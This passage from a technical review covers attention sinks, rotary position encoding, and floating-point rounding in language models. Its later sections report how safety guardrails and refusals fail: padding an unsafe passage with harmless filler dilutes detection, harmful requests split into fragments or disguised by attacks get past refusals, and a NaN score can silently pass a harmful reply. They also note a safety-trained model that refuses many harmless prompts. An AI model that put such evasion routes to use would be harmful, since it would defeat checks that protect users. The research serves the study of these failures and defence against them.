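To test whether particular neurons cause the large vectors, Yona and colleagues identified the neurons that add most to the start token's vector and set their outputs to zero. This sharply shortened the vectors of both the start token and the repeated words. They found such neurons in all four models they examined, but the number of repeats needed to form a sink varied widely among the models.

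They also wrote a patch that copies a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink should form, to every later position. This stops the neuron from enlarging a repeated word's hidden state but keeps the ordinary sink, because the patch does not change the first token. The last column below gives the range of score changes across five standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Repeats needed for a sink | Benchmark change after the patch |
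|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,000 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | −1.11 to −0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Not reported |

The patch may slightly reduce performance, since Mistral scored a little lower on all five benchmarks. The evidence that the patch helps is weaker. Yona and colleagues showed example outputs from before and after the patch but did not measure how often patched models still drift into unrelated text. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that these neurons enlarge the vectors than that the enlarged vectors cause the unrelated text.

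Yona and colleagues also could not explain why repeating *Another*, *bit* or *dust* did not create a sink in LLaMA 2. The way the first attention layer marks the first token was specific to LLaMA 2, so the other models must do it somewhat differently. Sequences of non-identical tokens can trigger the same fault, so a filter for repeated words would not remove it.

In newer models, attention may gather on the first token before that token's vector becomes extreme. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, followed 50 prompts through Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, but the abrupt jump to extreme activations came at layer 6 in both groups. A patch that blocks the jump might therefore leave some sinks in place in a model like Qwen3.

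### What training contributes

In the standard training run by Gu and colleagues, the attention sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15.20% to 41.08%. Training length and weight decay are part of the training procedure, and the architecture was the same throughout.

The length of the training sequences also affects how many attention sinks form. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only this length. Sinks were common in models trained on much longer sequences than 128 tokens, but almost none formed at that length. The models predicted text about equally well.

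Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks limit what they call over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers or over a long input, the tokens' vectors can become too alike to be useful. A head that attends to a sink mixes in very little information from other tokens. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from *greatest* to *best*, and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the start token.

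On this account, larger models should have stronger sinks because they have more layers that mix information. The Llama 3.1 models fit this prediction. The share of heads that gave the start token more than 80% of their attention was 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.49% in the 70-billion model and 78.29% in the 405-billion model. These are finished models that differ in more than depth, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs.

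A model can depend on its sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on text that always began with a start token. When they removed that token, the share of heads with a sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, and the model's prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a start token put the sink on whatever token came first and had an error of 2.70. Developers therefore cannot simply delete the sink from a finished model, but this does not mean every language model needs one.

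*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax attention model must develop a sink, however its developers train it, if it is to combine information from its input when a trigger token appears and output zero otherwise. Attention based on ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the same task without a sink. The proof covers one kind of task, but the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does something very similar.

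Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, conclude instead that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. They removed almost all of the sink from a small softmax model by changing its objective and leaving its architecture alone. Their models had only about one million parameters, but the result itself is compatible with the proof. A model needs a way to do nothing only if its task sometimes requires that, and the objective sets the task. When the task does require it, a softmax model has few options other than a sink.

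The repeated-word failure is easier to attribute to architecture than the sink is. The convergence theorem holds for any weights that meet its conditions, so training cannot remove the limit. Training can still affect how many repeats it takes to trigger the failure, because the weights determine the gaps between scores. This may partly explain why Llama 3 needed about nine times as many repeats as LLaMA 1.

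The theorem's condition on position encoding also suggests comparing GPT-2 with models that use RoPE. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so two copies of a word have different vectors before they reach the first layer. When Gu and colleagues gave models a single token repeated throughout the input, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which all use RoPE. Every copy of the token had the same massive activations in these models, so the first no longer stood out. In GPT2-XL, the share was 62.28%, compared with 77.00% on natural text.

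Gu and colleagues proved that this must happen, because without position vectors in the embeddings, identical tokens at the start of an input have identical vectors in every layer. GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways, but the proof makes its position encoding the likely reason for the contrast. However, the result concerns sinks and does not show that GPT-2 can repeat a word indefinitely.

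### Designs that remove or replace the sink

If sinks exist so that heads can do nothing, a design that gives heads another way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested one such design in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). It keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between zero and one computed from the current token. When those numbers are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

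In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Text prediction improved slightly, and the gate slowed the model by less than 2%. Qiu and colleagues also tried variants that show which feature of the gate matters.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
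|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that cannot close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where a gate that could not close fully left the sink almost unchanged. This is expected if the sink exists to let a head do nothing. The gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, so the two do not always occur together. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in their tiny models. Gating may only have this effect on the sink in larger models.

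OpenAI chose another method for its open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax. With sᵢⱼ as the score between positions i and j, and b as the term that the bias contributes, the weight becomes

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

The weights can now sum to less than one. With b = 0, three tokens with scores of −5 receive about 2% of the weight in total instead of all of it, and the rest goes to no token.

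Gu and colleagues had tested a similar design in their small models, giving each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The sink moved entirely to the extra key, the massive activations disappeared, and the models predicted text as well as before. In gpt-oss, some of the sink at the first position remains. Yang and Song measured attention to that position in the model's full-attention layers, and they strengthened that attention by editing the vectors in earlier layers.

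Removing the sink does not necessarily remove the confusion behind the repeated-word failure. The table below gives a formula for each design that shows whether one attention layer can distinguish a single token from a run of copies. The formulas ignore position and assume that nothing comes before the run. The token's value vector is v, its score with itself is s, the gate is g and the sigmoid function is σ.

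| Design | Output for one token | Output for n copies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | v | v |
| Softmax with a gate | g·v | g·v |
| Softmax with a learned sink term | eˢ/(eᵇ + eˢ) · v | neˢ/(eᵇ + neˢ) · v |
| Sigmoid without the sum-to-one rule | σ(s) · v | nσ(s) · v |

Gated attention gives the same output in both cases because the gate depends only on the current token, so the convergence argument still applies even though the attention sink has almost disappeared. The practical effect could be milder, however, because a lone token in such a model may no longer trigger the neurons that enlarge its vector.

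With the learned sink term, if s and b are equal, a single token receives half of its value vector and 500 copies receive 99.8% of it. Yona and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because it relies on a lone token giving all its weight to itself. The model could in principle use the difference in outputs to detect a long run. But the instruction before the run still loses weight as the number of copies grows, so the model might detect the repetition and still lose information about what the user asked.

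Neither design comes with direct evidence that removing or replacing the sink fixes the repeated-word failure. The main experiments by Qiu and colleagues cover text prediction, standard benchmarks, training stability and long inputs. OpenAI's model card lists tests for jailbreaks and hallucinations, but none with long runs of a single word. Qiu and colleagues released models with and without the gate, so other researchers could compare how they handle repeated words without training anything.

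Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a current model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 replace softmax attention with a fixed-size running memory, which the convergence theorem does not cover.

### Counting repeated words

Models also make mistakes when they count repeated words, and an attention sink is an obvious possible cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested this in five small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. When asked to count ten copies of *apple*, the two Llama models answered 8 and 14, and the smallest Qwen model answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

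If an attention sink were responsible, attention should collapse onto a few of the copies. Venkatesh measured how evenly the models spread their attention over the list and found almost no difference between ten identical words and a list with one *banana* among the apples. He then trained simple linear models to read the number of words from the internal vectors. In the smallest Llama model, these linear models recovered the number almost perfectly from every layer after the embeddings, although Llama's own answer was wrong.

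The error arose much later, in a feed-forward layer about 85–93% of the way through each of the three models that failed. In the smallest Llama, this layer pushed the answer to 8 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh examined. Switching the layer off changed the answer for 12 and 15 words from 8 to 16 but never produced the correct count, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the error.

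The claim that the model internally represents the correct count is less secure. The linear models were trained on only 13 prompts with repeated words, and those prompts differed only in the length of the list. The linear models may therefore have detected prompt length in the vectors, which would give the same number even if the model had not counted the words. This doubt does not affect the attention evidence, which shows no sign of a sink among the repeated words.

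Venkatesh's lists had at most 40 words, and most of the analysis used about ten. The models that Yona and colleagues examined needed between 450 and 4,000 repeats to form a sink, so his results do not conflict with theirs. The instruction keeps plenty of weight when the list is short, and the convergence theorem has no bearing on lists this short. Training seems a more likely source of these counting errors. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces corrected the count in the larger Llama model, and the smaller one counted repeated ones and zeros correctly but not repeated words.

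## Long inputs and position encoding

Many AI services run a separate guardrail model that classifies each prompt and reply as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how well such models classify long text. They took short passages with known labels from 17 safety benchmarks, surrounded each one with harmless Wikipedia text, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. From the shortest inputs to the longest, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by 50 percentage points, averaged over 15 guardrails, while the share of safe passages correctly passed fell by only about 1 point.

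The changes behind that small average ranged from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 17. Most of the guardrails labeled more inputs safe as length increased. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 66.1% of unsafe passages at 256 words and 14.5% at 32,768, while its accuracy on safe passages rose from 92.1% to 98.3%. Others often failed to answer in the required format. At the greatest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted each one as an error.

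Position encoding is a plausible cause of safety failures on long inputs. Developers train guardrails almost entirely on short text, and rotary position encoding, the usual way of marking position, works poorly at distances that did not occur in training.

### How rotary encoding marks distance

Rotary encoding splits each query and key vector of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position m, it turns pair i through the angle

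m · b^(−2i/d)

Here i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a fixed number called the base. The angle is in radians, and a full turn is 2π, or about 6.28. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, pair i contributes

|qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (m − n) · b^(−2i/d))

to the attention score, where φᵢ is the angle between the two points before rotation. The positions enter only through m − n, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand. Two words five tokens apart get the same rotation at the start of a document as at the end.

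The pairs turn at very different speeds. The table lists the speeds for Llama 2, which has b = 10,000, d = 128 and a training input length of 4,096 tokens.

| Pair | Tokens for a full turn | Turns within 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 0.65 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | 0.075 |

The slowest pair covers less than 8% of a turn during training, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete one. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, those slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and training did nothing to make the resulting scores sensible. The fast pairs avoid this problem because they passed through every angle many times during training. *Giraffe* (2023) describes early tests in which models with rotary encoding degraded quickly beyond their training length.

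According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), most open models have used rotary encoding since 2022. BLOOM instead uses ALiBi, which leaves the vectors unchanged and lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5 rotate only part of each vector. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding and gets word order from its running-memory layers.

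### Stretching the encoding

Developers can adjust the rotation so that a model can handle longer inputs. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant κ, as *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) explains. With κ = 4, position 16,384 gets the angles that position 4,096 had in training, so no pair turns further than it did in training. But one step now turns the fastest pair by a quarter of a radian instead of a full radian, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

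NTK scaling avoids most of this drawback by raising the base. Raising it from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the slowest pair's full turn from about 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million, while the fastest pair still turns once every 6.3 tokens. A dynamic version changes the base only when the input exceeds the training length. YaRN, a popular refinement, treats fast and slow pairs differently and adjusts the sharpness of the softmax. *LaMPE* (2025) distinguishes changes to the base from another family of methods that reassign the position numbers, for instance by giving all positions beyond some range the same value.

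These adjustments usually work better with some extra training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the useful amount at one to five billion tokens of long documents.

Without such adjustments, the encoding can make a model collapse on long inputs. When Chen and colleagues compared six guardrails with the general models they were built on, they had to apply YaRN to the base models of PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard to prevent this.

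### Theoretical limits

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, derived a minimum base b for a given input length L. Liu rounds the speed of the slowest pair to 1/b. If this pair completed a full turn within the input, two distant positions would look alike, so L must stay below 2πb. For b = 10,000, this limit is 62,832 tokens, somewhat more than the exact figure in the table.

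A stricter condition concerns depth. Over L tokens the slowest pair turns through L/b radians, and Liu takes the cosine of that angle as the share of the pair's alignment that survives one layer. If each of N layers multiplies the alignment by this cosine, and the product must stay above a threshold ε, then

cos(L/b)^N ≥ ε, and so b ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))

With ε = 0.95, a 32-layer model needs a base of at least 72,394 for inputs of 4,096 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers and the same input length, but its base is only 10,000.

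Llama 2 works at 4,096 tokens, although the formula implies that only cos(0.4096)³², or about 6%, of the alignment survives. The more likely explanation is that the formula's assumptions are too strict, though Liu suggests that average benchmark scores hide the damage. The 0.95 threshold is a choice, and multiplying across layers is doubtful because each layer rotates newly computed queries and keys and passes on unrotated values. Liu's best practical evidence is that several groups extended Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens by raising its base to about 500,000. But the formula requires a base of 579,145 for that length and depth, so these models also fall short of it. Their success fits the simpler explanation that a higher base keeps the slow pairs within familiar angles.

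*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, September 2026) describes a conflict between two requirements for the encoding. A head should score the relevant token above irrelevant ones at any distance; in the paper's example, a query from *country* should always score *France* above *chair*. The head should also detect when a token moves by one place. The fast pairs provide this sensitivity but disturb the ranking, while the slow pairs keep the ranking steady but hardly change from one position to the next.

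Let D(m) be the score of *France* minus the score of *chair* at distance m. Over a long input, the fast pairs' contribution to D behaves approximately like random noise with mean zero and variance U²/2, where U is the combined strength of those pairs. If the slow pairs give *France* a steady lead of 1, the noise reverses the preference at about 8% of distances when U = 1 and about 24% when U = 2. Lowering U makes reversals rarer but also makes adjacent positions harder to distinguish.

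As inputs get longer, more pairs rotate often enough to behave like noise. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a head must fail in one of two ways beyond some length. Either its preference between two tokens reverses at more than a tolerated share of distances, or moving a token by one position never changes the score by at least a chosen minimum. The theorem covers a single head, one fixed comparison between two tokens, and input lengths that meet its calibration conditions. It does not limit a whole model, which can use some heads for content and others for position.

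The conflict seems to matter in trained models. Wu, Du and Peng strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, without retraining, and tested the results on 49 sets of long-input tasks. Scores improved on 31 sets for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 points, and on 32 sets for Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 25 points. These gains are optimistic estimates because the researchers chose the best of several settings on the same examples they used to measure the improvement. The tasks covered reasoning and retrieval but not safety.

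### Dilution by harmless text

Long inputs also dilute the attention that unsafe tokens receive, regardless of their position. Because softmax weights sum to one, every harmless token takes some attention away from the unsafe ones. Suppose an input contains 100 unsafe tokens, and each has an attention score 4 points above that of every harmless token. Each unsafe token then gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the unsafe tokens receive 95% of the attention when there are 300 harmless tokens, but 15% when there are 30,000. To keep their original share, their lead would have to grow by ln 100, or about 4.6 points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect softmax crowding.

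Chen and colleagues built a second test set to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. In this set, copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole input. Detection fell 18 points, from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. When harmless text filled the rest of the input instead, detection fell 51 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%. They attribute the difference, about 33 points, to dilution.

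Some of the 33 points in this comparison could come from distance. An input full of copies always has one close to the end, where the guardrail produces its verdict. If attention faded with distance, the guardrail could still use that copy, so the fading would hurt only in the test with filler.

Chen and colleagues also varied the position of the unsafe passage, and a simple decline with distance cannot explain their results. With such a decline, guardrails should do best when the passage comes last. In prompts, they did best when it came either first or last. In replies, they did best when it came first, at every length, and did no better when it came last than when it came in the middle. Position encoding could still contribute to their weaker performance on passages in the middle.

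Attention measurements inside six of the guardrails support dilution more directly. The final token's attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs, and that attention shifted to the harmless text. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the input, attention to them rose.

Chen and colleagues masked everything except the unsafe passage and the standard instructions. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of harmless text instead of the unsafe passage, detection fell to 24.0%. Masking normally leaves tokens at their original positions. If it did so here, the passage was as far from the end as before, and masking the competing text was enough to recover much of the lost detection.

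Filler other than Wikipedia text also reduced detection by the same six guardrails, by 41 points for chat transcripts, 35 for computer code and 33 for Chinese text.

### Refusal in long contexts

Long inputs weaken a main model's refusals much less than a guardrail's verdicts, at least when the harmful request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid 100 harmful requests in the text of books and tested 15 models. They counted a reply as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request. On average, 100% of replies were safe with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, and its rate fell from 100% to 55%.

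The models did far worse when the researchers split each request into fragments and the model had to infer the goal. On average, 55% of replies were safe with no added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Most of the loss therefore appeared in short inputs, where neither distance nor dilution can have much effect.

The position of the fragments had little effect either, and the models seemed able to find them. At 64,000 tokens, the open model gpt-oss-20b correctly pieced together at least 95% of the harmless goals, but only 40% of its replies to the most complex harmful goals were safe.

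Fu and colleagues conclude that models refuse explicit harmful requests more reliably than harmful goals they infer. This suggests that safety training is the cause, and further training did change the behaviour. One safety-trained version of a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe replies to 82.3% of the fragmented requests, compared with 34.2% for the original. It also refused 41.2% of harmless prompts in a separate test, up from 1.6%.

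### Does long reasoning weaken safety?

Reasoning models lengthen their own input by writing out a chain of thought before answering. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this weakens safety. Every reasoning token adds a term to the softmax denominator, which leaves less weight for the original input. The paper also argues that rotary encoding lowers the scores of input tokens as they get farther away, which shrinks the numerator too. It concludes that in models with this encoding, attention to their safety instructions inevitably fades.

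In their experiments, reasoning reduced refusals only under attack. Models refused more than 99% of plain harmful requests whether or not they reasoned. When the researchers disguised the requests with a known attack, Qwen3-8B refused 92.3% of them without reasoning and 57.4% with it. Under another attack, DeepSeek's standard and reasoning models refused at almost the same rate, 87.5% and 87.7%.

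The argument about the denominator is sound, but it describes the same dilution as before, which would occur with any position encoding. The argument about rotary encoding is much weaker, because a sum of cosines oscillates rather than fading steadily, and a score that did average out to zero would make the numerator exp(0) = 1, not zero. Wu, Xiong and colleagues did not test models with other encodings.

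Some of their own results are hard to explain by length. In one test, a prompt that encouraged reasoning reduced Llama 2 13B's refusal rate under attack by 26 percentage points, although the model's replies grew by only 27 tokens on average.

The proposed repair repeats the user's input after the reasoning, right before the answer. If distance from the input caused the drop in refusals, this should reverse most of it. For Qwen3-8B, the average refusal rate under three attacks was 74.7% without reasoning and 56.8% with it, and repeating the input raised it only to 61.8%. A fixed reminder to check for harm did slightly better, at 63.6%. Repeating the input also repeats the attack, which may limit the benefit. On mathematics problems with distracting text, repetition raised accuracy by about 3 points while the reminder slightly lowered it, so long reasoning probably does weaken the input's influence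 somewhat.

Fu and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect. At 64,000 tokens, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its safe replies to fragmented requests from 12% to 63%. The two findings can both be true, for reasons that don't involve rotary encoding. Extra reasoning gives a model more chance to notice a hidden goal, and in a related test the share of replies in which gpt-oss-20b failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. With a disguised request, extra reasoning may instead help the model work out what the user wants, which it must do before it can comply.

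### The shares of position, attention and training

The guardrails' 18-point loss on undiluted text is the best available estimate of the effect of length alone. Position encoding accounts for only part of that loss, since Chen and colleagues note that some inputs may also have exceeded the models' context windows. Most of the other 33 points probably come from dilution, which affects softmax attention under any position encoding.

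Training strongly affects how much worse a guardrail performs on long inputs. Four of the guardrails are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they share an architecture, including the position encoding. The table gives the percentage of unsafe passages each one caught.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
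| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 50.2 | 44.5 |

At 16,384 words, GuardReasoner caught more than three times as many unsafe passages as Nemotron Guard V3. The difference must come from the guardrails' training, their prompts and the form of their answers, since GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning. All four guardrails still lost at least 39 points, so none of these training methods overcame the problem.

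Chen and colleagues found that guardrail training strengthens the attention heads that pick out unsafe text, mostly heads that already did so in the base model. Training could in principle teach a guardrail to give unsafe tokens the larger lead that a long input needs, but short examples never require a lead that large.

Ordinary training also gives models little practice with distant tokens. Mohsin and colleagues cite a large collection of web text in which fewer than 20% of token pairs in a 2,048-token window were more than 1,024 tokens apart. Even if every document filled the window, the figure would be only about 25%, because tokens in the first half of the window have no earlier tokens that far away.

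None of these studies retrained the same guardrail with several position encodings, which would test the effect of encoding directly. The nearest experiment is in *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), which trained separate 259-million-parameter models with rotary encoding, ALiBi, and LongRoPE, a rotary variant for long inputs. Under all three, benchmark scores rose as the training window grew to an intermediate length, then fell. The experiment varied the length of the training text, not of the test inputs, and did not measure safety, so it is only indirect evidence that the encoding matters little. It also suggests that training guardrails on much longer text could worsen their performance.

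### Repairing guardrails without retraining

Chen and colleagues proposed two fixes that don't change the model's weights. One, chunked detection, cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classifies each piece separately, and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. This way, at most a few hundred harmless words can dilute an unsafe passage.

The other repair sharpens attention in the 1–10% of heads that best pick out unsafe text. It divides their scores by a number τ below one before the softmax. In the earlier example, 100 unsafe tokens with a lead of 4 points received 15% of the attention among 30,000 harmless ones. With τ = 0.5, the lead doubles to 8 points and the share rises to 91%. Changing only these heads avoids disturbing others that rely on an attention sink.

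The best settings depend on length, so a lookup table sets them according to the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. If the unmodified guardrail classifies an input as unsafe, that result is kept. The researchers tested six guardrails on five benchmarks. They measured recall on the two benchmarks that contained only attacks, and F1, which also penalises false alarms, on the other three. Chunking raised the average score by 21.8 points, and sharpening raised it by 12.6.

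Chunking helped most on the longest inputs. On the Wikipedia test, the unmodified guardrails' F1 score fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768, whereas with chunking it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. PolyGuard, which already handled these benchmarks well, did not improve. Chunking also processes more tokens in total, while sharpening takes about as much computation as running the original guardrail.

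Chunking also prevents a guardrail from connecting fragments in different pieces, so the guardrail could judge every piece correctly and still miss a harmful goal divided in the way Fu and colleagues describe. The five benchmarks do not test for this. Sharpening leaves the input whole, but it amplifies tokens that already stand out as unsafe, and these fragments may not stand out.

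## Overflow and rounding errors

The failures described so far would occur even with exact arithmetic. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so they round most results and cannot store one that is too large. Rounding usually does no harm, but it can change one word of an answer, and the rest of the answer may then change too. A larger fault in the software that does these calculations made ChatGPT write nonsense for several hours in February 2024.

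### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, but in binary. In 1.25 × 10³, the exponent gives the size of the number and the digits 1.25 give its precision. Each floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits allow larger numbers, while more fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number |
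|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 use 16, which halves the memory but reduces precision. FP16 also loses most of FP32's range. BF16, which is commonly used to run language models, keeps that range but is less precise than FP16. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the loss of precision with 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats round to 1.

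The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. FP16 can store every whole number up to 2,048, but only even ones from there to 4,096. BF16 starts skipping whole numbers above 256.

### Overflow and NaN

The softmax can overflow easily because it raises e to the power of each score. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, so e¹¹ (about 59,874) fits, but the computer records e¹² (about 162,755) as infinity. If the scores are 12, 11 and 10, the sum in the denominator is also infinite. The first weight becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, so the computer records it as NaN ("not a number"). The other two weights become zero.

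Programs prevent this by subtracting the largest score, M, from every score before taking the exponentials:

exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ) = exp(sⱼ − M) / Σₘ exp(sₘ − M)

The two sides are equal because the factor e^(−M) cancels. Subtracting the largest score, M, keeps every exponential at or below 1. The scores 12, 11 and 10 become 0, −1 and −2, and their exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which give the correct weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

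The subtraction doesn't help if a score is already infinite, since infinity minus infinity is also NaN. Other steps can also overflow, such as rescaling a vector to a standard size. This step squares every entry, and FP16 can't represent the square of any entry of 256 or more. Massive activations, the very large entries that often accompany attention sinks, can easily exceed 256, so programs usually do this step in FP32.

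Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives NaN. For example, if one token's key contains a NaN, every later token that attends to it gets a NaN score. That score makes the softmax sum NaN, which makes all of the later token's attention weights NaN.

Under the standard rules, comparing NaN with any number using greater than, less than or equal to returns false. As a hypothetical example, suppose a guardrail model gives each reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and a program blocks the reply if "score > 0.5". If an overflow inside the guardrail turns the score into NaN, the comparison is false and the program delivers the reply, however harmful it is.

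If the programmer had instead written a rule to deliver replies only when "score ≤ 0.5", the same NaN would have led the program to block the reply. The two rules give identical results for every ordinary score, so tests without a NaN would not reveal the difference.

There is little evidence of overflow in released open models. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest, comparing the output of the same models in BF16 and FP16. For the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the two formats gave different output for every prompt, and in the larger model the difference began at the first token. Overflow could explain this, because a model trained in BF16 can develop internal values above 65,504, which FP16 cannot store. Du and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is how these models used BF16 during training, but different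 outputs alone do not prove an overflow.

### How rounding changes a word

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In FP16, 2,049 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, the two nearest numbers the format can store, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, because each addition is rounded back down to 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050.

Models compute such sums constantly, since every entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. A graphics processor (GPU) often divides a long sum among many cores and then adds the partial results. Dividing the sum differently can slightly change the result.

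At temperature zero, these errors change the chosen token only if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. Du and colleagues wrote down the exact condition. Let z(v) be the score of token v in one format, and Δz(v) the change in that score when the model runs in another format. If token a has the highest score, token b overtakes it when

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

Suppose that after "The water is lower", a model scores *than* 0.02 higher than *today* as the next word. If a change of number format lowers the score of *than* by 0.01 and raises that of *today* by 0.02, *today* leads by 0.01 and the model writes *today*.

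Whether a rounding error changes the model's next word depends on the leading token's lead over the runner-up as well as on the size of the error. Du and colleagues tested which of the two predicts a change of word in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. A typical score changed by about 0.026 between number formats. Where the outputs diverged, the median lead was only about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. At comparable points in outputs that stayed the same, the median lead was about 5.9. Accumulated errors from earlier layers were about the same size in both groups, so they did not predict which outputs would change.

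When one word in an answer changes, the model uses the new word as input for the words that follow, so the rest of the answer can differ greatly from the original. When TinyLlama's answers to mathematics problems diverged, the two versions differed in length by 34 tokens on average and by up to 236.

### The same model on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding errors affect benchmark scores. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each model ran in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. With exact arithmetic, each model would give the same answers in all 12 setups.

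The table shows how much the results varied on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation across the 12 setups, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of answer length in tokens, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
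| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

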